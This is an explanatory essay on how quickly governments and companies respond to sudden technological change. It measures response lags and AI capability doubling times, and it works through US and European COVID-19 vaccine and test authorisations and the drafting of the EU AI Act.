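# How fast governments and companies respond to sudden advances in transformative technology

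## How institutional response time is measured

Institutional response time is how long a government or company takes to act on a change in a technology. A parliament has to debate a bill, a regulator usually consults before it writes a rule, and many boards approve spending once a year, while the technology keeps changing. For example, the strongest AI systems of one year look ordinary by the next, but the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, is still taking effect in stages.

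Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology's tendency to change faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, illustrates it with nanotechnology in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Fifteen years earlier, he had sat in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern the field, yet in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, argues in The Bridge (2018) that the US government's attempt to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s ended in a modest settlement after rival web browsers had already made the case moot. But Microsoft settled with the government in 2001, while Firefox 1.0 came out in 2004 and Google Chrome in 2008, so their competition may owe something to the case.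 Thierer's better evidence is the US Department of Transportation's admission that the speed of driverless car development threatened to outpace its conventional procedures.

How long a response takes is a separate question from whether a fast response is a good one. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, governments can intervene while a technology is young but cannot be sure what it will do, and once they can see the effects, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would escape the pacing problem but still would not know what to write. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for AI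 as an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

### Four lags and four dates

Economists had to measure this kind of delay when they tried to steady the business cycle. Milton Friedman argued in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) that a government fighting a slump faces three delays: before it sees the need to act, between seeing the need and acting, and between acting and the effects. By then the slump may be over, and the stimulus may feed the next boom. Later economists called the first two delays together the inside lag and the third the outside lag. For laws and investment plans, it helps to also separate making a decision from carrying it out, because a law may not bind anyone until years after it is signed.

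The response lag is the time from a signal, meaning a dated event such as a product release or an accident, until the response changes behaviour or outcomes. It has four consecutive parts. The recognition lag lasts until the responsible institution knows that it must act. The decision lag lasts until the institution makes a formal decision, such as signing a law or approving a budget. The implementation lag lasts until the decision binds anyone or somebody carries it out. The effect lag lasts from then until behaviour or outcomes change.

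Institutions seldom record the day they realised they had to act, and changes in behaviour are hard to date. Four other dates can usually be found in public documents, and they make it possible to compare cases as different as a vaccine and a power station.

| Date | What fixes it | What the date closes |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A release, an accident, a published finding | Nothing; the clock starts |
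| Decision | A signed law, an agency's order, an approved budget | Recognition lag and decision lag together |
| Binding effect | The first day on which somebody must comply, or on which the work begins | Implementation lag |
| First use | The first dose, refused licence, fine or working installation | The earliest visible part of the effect lag |

The signal chosen as the starting point can change the measured response time more than anything the institution does. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after a crash in Ethiopia and 135 days after the model's first crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The three-day figure measures how quickly the agency acted after the second crash, while the 135-day figure measures how long passengers flew on the aircraft after the first.

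A measure must also define what counts as a response. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about robots that run on general AI models, Liu (2026) offers a strict definition: a response must change an enforceable obligation, open a formal regulatory or competition review, activate a funded programme or deliver material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Under this definition, a regulator has responded once it opens a formal review, even if it has not yet signed a rule. Liu also warns that speed can mislead where coverage is poor, since a regulator may react quickly to the few deployments that companies report and never learn of the rest.

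Part of the recognition lag for AI is the time it takes to build a test that can reveal the change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its staff spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, and one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the test separated one generation of models from the next. AISI ran the test with no human defenders on the network and with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. Running existing tests also takes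 time. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, needs at least one to two weeks to run its standard set of tasks on a new model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How much changes during a lag

If a capability doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during a lag of L months. Over a 24-month lag, it grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four. This growth depends only on the ratio of L to T. If an institution cuts its lag from 24 months to 12, growth at the four-month doubling time falls from 64-fold to 8-fold, but it returns to 64-fold if the doubling time also halves.

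Current doubling times are based on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring this with the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated its estimates with an enlarged set of 228 tasks, mostly in software. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (which METR rounds to seven months), every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

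AISI ran a similar exercise on cyberattack tasks, with a stricter standard of 80% success. It estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of that trend too. AISI also used METR's software results to estimate a doubling time at 80% success, which was 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

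| Doubling time | What it describes | Growth in 6 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 months | Software tasks, trend since 2019 | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 4.7 months | Cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |
| 4 months | Software tasks since late 2024, with Mythos Preview | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
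| 89 days | Software tasks, trend since 2024 | 4.2-fold | 17-fold | about 300-fold |

The figures in the last column vary so much that quoting any single one calls for caution. METR's January release alone supports growth of 11-fold or 300-fold over two years, depending on where the trend line starts. The 89-day estimate covers the shortest period and relies heavily on long tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A doubling time of four to five months is a safer working figure, because AISI and METR both got close to it using different tasks.

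An error in one model's horizon matters far less than an error in the doubling time. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, horizons grow enough to offset that drop in under six weeks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to include the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at the same rate, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not account for the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

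It may also be shrinking. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR did not claim that the growth of time horizons had sped up by the same factor. If it had, a two-year lag that used to mean 11-fold growth would mean well over 100-fold growth. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.

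None of these curves is certain to continue for the next two years, and AISI describes its own as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Officials have nevertheless begun to plan on the short timescale. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", as Computer Weekly reported in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

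### Why task length does not measure risk or economic effect

A horizon measures how hard a task is, in human working time, for a particular set of tasks, so a horizon 64 times as long does not mean 64 times the danger or output. A January 2026 note by one of the measure's main developers lists its limits (METR, 2026). Horizons on visual computer tasks, where a model has to work from what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Some work is worth handing over only if the model succeeds more than 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon does not show whether it can. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that people can hand over, since more capable models tend to fail in more complicated ways, and each failure then takes more human labour to fix. Estimating an economic effect from a horizon would require knowing how long people spend writing instructions,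 waiting, checking and redoing work.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours with no knowledge of the project. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added work that calls for judgement. In one exercise, models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

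The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. METR had already warned in May that its tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models and that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data of this kind that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI does in real work, and that the gap is widening. He is right that they overstate it, but the success rate in OpenAI's data still doubled in seven months, which is fast by the standard of any legislature.

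As a measure of risk, a task test leaves out who can get the model, which safeguards are on and how well the target defends itself. AISI says its results do not show how cyber capabilities would fare against defended, real-world systems. The growth factor is useful more narrowly, as an indication of how much the technical facts behind a rule, such as a threshold or a list of dangerous abilities, may have changed between the time the rule is drafted and the day it becomes binding.

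### Institutional friction

So far L has been a fixed number for each institution. *The Politics of Attention* (2005), by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, and related work give reasons to doubt that it is fixed. A legislature can take up only a few subjects at once, and officials set aside signals about the others until something forces a subject on to the agenda. A proposal then has to pass a series of veto points, where a committee, a second chamber, a president or a court can stop it. Jones and Baumgartner call the combined resistance institutional friction. Weak signals do not overcome it, so policy stays the same while its mismatch with the world grows. When a signal is strong enough, attention shifts to the subject suddenly and the legislature corrects the accumulated mismatch in one large step, sometimes overcorrecting.

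Jones and Baumgartner expect long periods of inaction followed by sudden changes, which differs from the common complaint that government just gets slower. Thierer borrows the writer Jonathan Rauch's word "demosclerosis" for the way programmes pile up until a state can no longer adapt. Rauch's account implies that the ability to adapt declines steadily.

Jones and Baumgartner tested whether governments respond in proportion to the signals they receive, using budgets because they record government choices in comparable numbers every year. If officials weighed many independent signals and adjusted each programme in proportion, the yearly percentage changes should form roughly a bell curve, as sums of many independent influences do. The researchers assembled inflation-adjusted changes in US federal budget authority, by category of spending, from 1947 onwards. Compared with a bell curve, the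 distribution has a taller, narrower peak close to zero, fewer moderate changes, and many more very large increases and cuts. Statisticians call this shape high kurtosis.

*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003), by Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen, compared 15 sets of data, including election results, stock market returns, several stages of policymaking and government budgets. All had the peaked shape with heavy tails, but the pattern was more extreme where collective decisions were harder to reach. This suggests that budgets do more than pass on sudden shocks such as wars and recessions, because shocks alone should not produce a pattern that varies with the number of procedural hurdles. Jones, Baumgartner and a larger group later found the same kind of distribution in the budgets of several Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary, and a milder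 form in local government.

This evidence covers the size of changes and does not record how long they took. It also concerns spending more than rules, so it cannot be used to calculate a response lag. It is still a reason not to trust averages, because a government that has ignored a subject for three years may act on it in three weeks. One quick response is also weak evidence that the next will be quick.

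### Emergency procedures, delegated authority and advance commitments

Ordinary legislation faces the most obstacles, and governments and companies have created faster alternatives. One is the emergency procedure, which is available only when a defined emergency exists. It shortens the decision lag and often the implementation lag, but only after someone accepts that the emergency is real. The FAA's emergency order grounding the 737 MAX took effect the day the agency issued it, but the agency issued it only after a second crash.

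Delegated authority is power that a legislature has given an agency to make or change rules without a new law. Carvão and colleagues trace the American model to bodies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 and empowered in 1906 to set maximum railway rates. The legislature passes through its veto points once, in advance, and the agency can then make later changes alone. The agency can still be slow, and the powers its statute gives it may not fit a technology that nobody foresaw.

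An advance commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a particular event occurs. Because the institution decides in advance, its decision lag can in principle fall to zero. Under deposit insurance, for example, the US government commits to repaying insured savers if their bank fails, so officials do not have to debate whether to do so in the week of the failure. The speed of the response then depends on how clear the trigger is and who decides whether it has been met. A bank failure is a clear-cut event, and an authority with a legal duty determines whether it has happened. A promise to act once a technology becomes "too dangerous" requires someone to judge when that point has been reached, and the judge is often the party that stands to lose from acting.

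## Emergency authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines and tests, 2020

In 2020 the United States used the same emergency procedure for COVID-19 vaccines and tests, with opposite results. Americans received the first authorised vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, faster than any earlier vaccine. Tests were far easier to make, and a government laboratory had a working one within days. But for most of February, the procedure stopped other laboratories from using their own tests. Delay was harmful because the epidemic was growing exponentially. If infections double every five days, they multiply 32-fold in 25 days.

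### How emergency use authorisation works

An emergency use authorisation (EUA) permits the use of a medical product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, or a new use of an approved product. According to early FDA guidance, the power to issue EUAs comes from the Project BioShield Act, which Congress passed in 2004, three years after the anthrax letter attacks.

Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* (2020), a cabinet secretary must normally first determine that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one. The Secretary of Homeland Security does this for an attack inside the country, the Secretary of Defense for a threat to troops, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) for an outbreak. The HHS Secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency authorisations for a type of product,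 such as tests. After that, the FDA can authorise individual products of that type.

Officials can open this route early because a potential emergency is enough, and past authorisations have followed quickly. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, its record of these declarations, dates the declaration for H7N9 bird flu tests to 19 April 2013 and the first authorised test to 22 April. The gap was one day for Ebola tests in 2014. For an mpox vaccine in 2022, the declaration and the authorisation took effect on the same day.

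An EUA requires less evidence of effectiveness than full approval, as FDA's 2017 guidance states (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021). A new drug normally needs substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies, whereas for an EUA, FDA has to conclude only that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective". The disease must also be serious or life-threatening, the known and potential benefits must outweigh the risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. Under the statute, FDA considers data from controlled trials "if available", so a trial is not strictly required.

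For COVID-19 vaccines, which healthy people would take in enormous numbers, FDA asked for much more than the statutory minimum. It wanted at least one well-designed phase 3 trial, the large final stage of human testing, with clear and compelling results. It also wanted a median of two months of safety follow-up after the last dose, whereas a full licence application typically includes at least six months. FDA granted Pfizer's vaccine a full licence on 23 August 2021, more than eight months after authorising it. That gap probably overstates the time emergency authorisation saved, because Pfizer had less reason to hurry its licence application once it could supply the vaccine.

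Emergency powers can remain in force years after the rush that justified them. FDA did not revoke the authorisations of three COVID-19 vaccines, including Pfizer's, until 2025, according to its *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025). In June 2026 the HHS Secretary determined that the remaining declarations were no longer justified. The February 2020 declaration for tests is due to end on 26 December 2026, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026). The declaration for drugs and vaccines lasts until 29 June 2027, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page.

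### From the genome to the first dose

Chinese scientists and an Australian colleague published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna, working with the US National Institutes of Health, gave a volunteer the first dose of its experimental vaccine 65 days later, on 16 March. On 27 March, the HHS Secretary issued the declaration that allowed emergency authorisation of drugs and vaccines. No vaccine was ready for authorisation until more than eight months later, so the timing of the declaration did not delay the vaccines.

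On 15 May the government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between HHS and the Department of Defense. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's audit office, describes how officials backed six vaccines across three platforms. A platform is a basic method that can be used to make different vaccines. Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, as did Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. No regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine before 2020, and officials backed other platforms too in case mRNA failed.

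Vaccine development typically takes ten years or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2020). Much of that time is spent waiting, because later stages cost the most and firms prefer to see the results of one stage before they pay for the next. In 2020 they overlapped the stages instead.

| Step | Usual practice | Practice in 2020 |
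|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Firms finish the main studies before human trials | At least half of the six firms began human trials with some studies unfinished |
| Human trial phases | Mostly one after another | Every firm that reached phase 3 started it before phase 1 had ended |
| Review of phase 2 data | About six months, at one firm | Three weeks, at the same firm |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After testing | During trials |

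The firms could start human trials early partly because they had data from other vaccines on the same platforms. One had already run more than ten animal toxicology studies on its platform and saw no need to repeat them for COVID-19. All six still collected safety and antibody data from small groups before moving to large trials. But one firm told GAO that it had not taken the time to find the lowest effective dose, so it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed. Larger doses also mean that fewer people can be vaccinated when supply is short.

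Pfizer's phase 3 trial randomly assigned 43,548 people to receive the vaccine or a placebo, in groups of almost equal size. Its main analysis included 170 cases of COVID-19, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Efficacy is the proportional reduction in the rate of disease, here roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%. Moderna's trial had 30,420 participants, with 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 94.1%.

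These trials had to wait for enough participants to fall ill, so they produced results much sooner in the severe epidemic of autumn 2020 than they would have in a country with few infections. The short follow-up left questions open, including how long protection lasted and whether one dose would be enough. The initial trials excluded pregnant women and most children.

Pfizer applied for an EUA on 20 November, and FDA granted it on 11 December. FDA's formal review took 21 of the 335 days between the publication of the genome and authorisation. Most of the remaining time was spent designing the vaccine and gathering evidence about it, which an emergency declaration could not replace. Americans outside the trials received their first doses on 14 December, and FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine on 18 December.

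Most people still had to wait for a vaccine. By the end of January 2021 the manufacturers had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. Too few plants could fill vials, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. To help, the government gave vaccine suppliers priority for scarce materials and sped up visas for foreign technicians. By 27 March, health care providers had reported giving 147.8 million doses.

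### Who carried the financial risk

Firms usually wait for test results before expanding production, because if the vaccine fails, they will have paid for a factory with no product to make. If they manufacture during trials, someone has to pay for doses that may prove useless. GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* examined how the US government shared this cost with the six firms. Between March and November 2020, the government made awards worth an estimated $12.8 billion for the development, manufacture or purchase of a first 600 million doses. It agreed to these purchases before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

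The government took on much of the risk that Moderna's vaccine would fail. In April 2020 HHS awarded the company $430 million for trials and other development. In August the Department of Defense ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each and agreed to pay in instalments as Moderna reached milestones, whether or not FDA had authorised the vaccine. Moderna would earn another $3 per dose if it obtained authorisation by 31 January 2021, which it did six weeks early.

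Pfizer's contract left more of the risk with the company. The government promised to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each, but would pay only once FDA had authorised or licensed the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered the doses. If the vaccine failed, Pfizer would receive no American payment, although BioNTech did have development money from the German government. The higher price may partly reflect the extra risk, but the two contracts differed in too many other ways to be sure.

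Pfizer developed its vaccine without American development money and was the first to have one authorised, so a company with its resources did not need that money to move quickly. The money mattered more for Moderna, which had never brought a product to market. Officials told GAO that the interim payments had helped Moderna's cash flow. Funding development also gave the government access to the factories of the firms it funded, but not to Pfizer's.

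The government limited its losses with clauses that let it end a contract if a vaccine failed. By late March 2021 only three of the six vaccines had US authorisation, and Sanofi, whose production award was worth $1.8 billion, had not yet begun phase 3. Even several failed vaccines would have cost little compared with the pandemic. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to the whole programme, less than 1% of the $2 trillion or more that Congress approved in a single relief law in March 2020.

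### Britain and the European Union

Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the United States, and gave its first dose outside a trial on 8 December. It used regulation 174 of its Human Medicines Regulations 2012, which allows temporary supply of an unlicensed medicine in response to the spread of a disease. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, partly credited Brexit. But EU medicines law still applied in Britain until the end of the year and allowed any member state to authorise temporary supply in the same way.

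The EU instead chose a conditional marketing authorisation, a real licence, valid for a year and renewable, that regulators can grant on less complete data than usual if the company commits to supplying the rest. The European Medicines Agency recommended it on 21 December, eight days ahead of its original schedule, and the European Commission granted it the same day. Countries across the EU began vaccinating together on 27 December, though a few had started the day before.

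The British, EU and US regulators all relied on the same main trial, so their different procedures could affect only the last few weeks of a process that took about 11 months everywhere. Britain and the EU had been reviewing data in batches since October, before Pfizer had final results. The United States held a public meeting of outside experts the day before it authorised the vaccine. The EU took 19 days longer than Britain, and in return got a single licence for all its members, with continuing obligations on the manufacturer.

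### The testing delay

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, began developing a test in mid-January, and the first American case was diagnosed on 20 January, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The test worked in CDC's own laboratory, but there was a problem with the kits it made for public health laboratories around the country. An HHS review, *Summary of the Findings* (2020), concluded that one of the three reagents in the first batch was probably contaminated, and that a single person walking between rooms could have caused it. CDC scientists later found a design fault in another component.

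Other laboratories could have filled the gap. Many American hospitals and universities design tests for their own patients, and FDA had long claimed authority over these tests but generally chose not to enforce it. After the HHS Secretary declared the emergency for tests on 4 February 2020, FDA expected laboratories to obtain an EUA before using their own coronavirus tests on patients. The declaration was meant to make unapproved products available sooner, but it added a requirement for these laboratories.

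FDA authorised CDC's test, also on 4 February, so the country relied on a single design. By 12 February CDC had publicly acknowledged that some laboratories were getting inconclusive results from the kits. FDA kept the requirement for another 17 days. By early March it had authorised only two tests, CDC's and one from public health laboratories in New York, according to Holland & Knight's *FDA Issues Guidance for Diagnostic Testing Applicable to Coronavirus Disease* (2020).

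On 29 February, as officials confirmed the first cases of community spread, FDA began allowing laboratories certified for high-complexity testing to use their own validated tests while they sought an EUA. The policy took effect immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Development and Regulation of Domestic Diagnostic Testing for Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). Since FDA could make this change in a day by issuing guidance, it could have done so on 12 February, or even on 4 February. On 16 March it went further with its *Policy for Diagnostic Tests for Coronavirus Disease-2019 during the Public Health Emergency* (2020), which let states oversee their own laboratories. FDA also said that, under certain conditions, it did not intend to object if manufacturers distributed commercial tests before authorisation.

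The FDA had reasons for caution. A test that misses infections can send contagious people home falsely reassured, and the CDC's kits had already proved faulty. The agency let manufacturers sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without prior authorisation, but many performed poorly and it had to tighten the rules in May. These problems justified checking tests, but they were a weak reason to make experienced laboratories wait while the official kit was known to be faulty. The policy of 29 February still required those laboratories to validate their tests.

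In the table below, the signal is the publication of the genome on 11 January 2020.

| Response | Decision | Binding effect | First use | Days from signal to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratories' own tests without prior authorisation | 29 February | 29 February | Early March | About 50 |
| Pfizer's vaccine in Britain | 2 December | 2 December | 8 December | 332 |
| Pfizer's vaccine in the United States | 11 December | 11 December | 14 December | 338 |
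| Pfizer's vaccine in the EU | 21 December | 21 December | 27 December | 351 |

A working test existed within nine days of the genome's publication, but faulty kits and paperwork took up most of the next six weeks. The vaccines took longer, at 11 months, but most of that time went on development and trials.

Emergency authorisation sped up vaccines but delayed tests, largely because of what the law allowed before the emergency. Nobody can normally sell an unapproved vaccine, so emergency authorisation could only make vaccines available sooner. Laboratories could already use their own tests in practice, so requiring emergency authorisation could only slow them down. Proposed emergency powers over AI carry the same risk where developers can release models without approval.

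### Why vaccines were a favourable case

Scientists had been working towards mRNA vaccines for years. In 2013, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA platform. A manufacturer can adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new virus by changing the vaccine's genetic sequence, without growing the virus, so Moderna could start work from the published genome alone.

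Earlier research on SARS and MERS, two related diseases, had also identified the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter human cells, as a promising vaccine target. Researchers had worked out how to hold the protein in the shape that provokes the best immune response.

Finally, companies and regulators agreed in advance on what counted as success. In June 2020 the FDA said that a vaccine should prevent disease, or reduce its severity, in at least 50% of the people who received it. Companies could plan their trials around that figure, and regulators did not have to argue about the standard after seeing the results. Both mRNA vaccines clearly exceeded it, which left little to dispute.

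Money and emergency powers would have achieved much less without this groundwork. HIV has had research funding and political attention for four decades, but the virus mutates quickly and evades the immune system, and there is still no licensed vaccine against it.

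## The European Union's AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The EU could license a COVID-19 vaccine within a year because it already had a law for licensing medicines, but it had to write a new law for AI. The AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states and sets rules for companies that develop, sell or use AI there. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages, some of the main ones not until August 2028.

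OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the Commission proposed the Act and well before Parliament and the Council agreed on a text. The two institutions had to fit rules for a new kind of product into a law that officials had designed for other kinds of product.

### The ordinary legislative procedure

Most EU laws pass through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission drafts a proposal, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must approve the same text. After each settles its own position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues to find a compromise, which both institutions confirm in formal votes. If they cannot agree at this first reading, the text can go to a second or third. No law has needed a third reading since 2013, according to the European Parliament's report on the laws it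 passed between 2019 and 2024, *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*.

The AI Act passed at first reading. European Sources Online records the dates of the main stages between the proposal and publication.

| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | – |
| Council's position | 6 December 2022 | 594 |
| Parliament's position | 14 June 2023 | 190 |
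| Deal in trilogue | 9 December 2023 | 178 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 187 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 49 |

The AI Act took 1,149 days, or about 38 months, from proposal to signature, almost twice the average of 20 months for EU laws of that parliamentary term. That average includes laws that Parliament rushed through in a crisis, but other laws that, like the AI Act, passed at first reading without an urgent procedure also averaged 20 months. The AI Act took about as long as laws that needed a second reading, which averaged 39 months according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024).

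Parliament and the Council spent most of this time working out their separate positions. Parliament's committees argued until December 2021 over which of them should lead on the bill, and more than four other committees gave opinions on the text. The trilogues, in which the institutions negotiated a compromise, took less than six months. The formalities after the deal took slightly longer than the negotiations, because lawyers and translators had to check the text in 24 languages before the final votes.

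The EU can legislate much faster. Under Parliament's urgent procedure, laws took an average of 1.7 months. Parliament used it for 61 laws between 2019 and 2024, mostly in response to Brexit, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. One of them, a law to speed up ammunition production, was proposed on 3 May 2023 and signed on 20 July. Article 122 of the EU's main treaty offers an even shorter route because it lets the Council act on a Commission proposal without Parliament. The Commission made 14 such proposals from 2020 to 2023, compared with five in the previous decade, and Parliament objected to being left out.

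Neither Article 122 nor the urgent procedure suited the AI Act. Measures under Article 122 must be temporary, economic and aimed at an exceptional difficulty, and the urgent procedure worked for narrow texts that almost everyone supported. The AI Act was a permanent law for a whole technology, and it raised many disputes, including one over police use of facial recognition.

### Rules for models in a law about uses

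The 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores applicants for credit. A company selling a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and, before selling it, check that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act places few or no duties on companies selling most other AI.

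This design depends on each system having an intended purpose. A large language model has no single purpose, because customers can use it to sort CVs, write advertisements or look for flaws in software. The proposal did not define general-purpose AI, as Tekla Emborg pointed out in *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

EU legislators were partly prepared for ChatGPT. National governments had begun drafting provisions on general-purpose systems in late 2021, and the Council included some in the position it adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, though it left the details for the Commission to settle later. After the release, the subject became one of the most contested in the bill. Parliament included requirements for the models themselves in its position of June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for models and proposed codes of conduct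 instead. The negotiators resolved the dispute only in the final trilogue, which ran for more than 30 hours over three days.

Their compromise was a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Every provider of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly half the number outsiders estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023.

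The dispute over models probably delayed the Act, but the chapter on models was still a quick response to ChatGPT by EU standards. The legislators signed the Act 561 days, or about 18 months, after ChatGPT's release. Even if the Commission had published a new proposal on the day of the release, a first reading of average length would have taken 20 months, and officials would have needed time to draft the proposal first. The EU therefore responded sooner by adding to a bill already before the legislators than it would have by starting a new one.

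### What can change without a new law

The legislators knew that the technology would keep changing, so they let the Commission amend some parts of the Act by "delegated act". A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission still has to consult experts and draft the text first, but it doesn't have to wait for Parliament and the Council to adopt separate positions, which took up most of the original 38 months.

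| Part of the Act | How it can change |
|---|---|
| The threshold of 10^25 operations | Delegated act |
| High-risk uses within eight listed areas, such as employment and education | Delegated act |
| The eight areas themselves | New legislation |
| Banned practices | New legislation |
| Definition of a general-purpose AI model, and the exemption for research | New legislation |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI models | Redrafting, with providers free to sign or not |

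The threshold needs this flexibility because technical progress can make it outdated. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so those models may fall below it. Cheaper computing may also bring models that are no longer remarkable above it. Negotiators settled the figure in December 2023, 32 months before the Commission could enforce the duties that depend on it. Even at the older doubling time of seven months, the length of software tasks that models can complete grows about 24-fold in that time. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act. It can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users.

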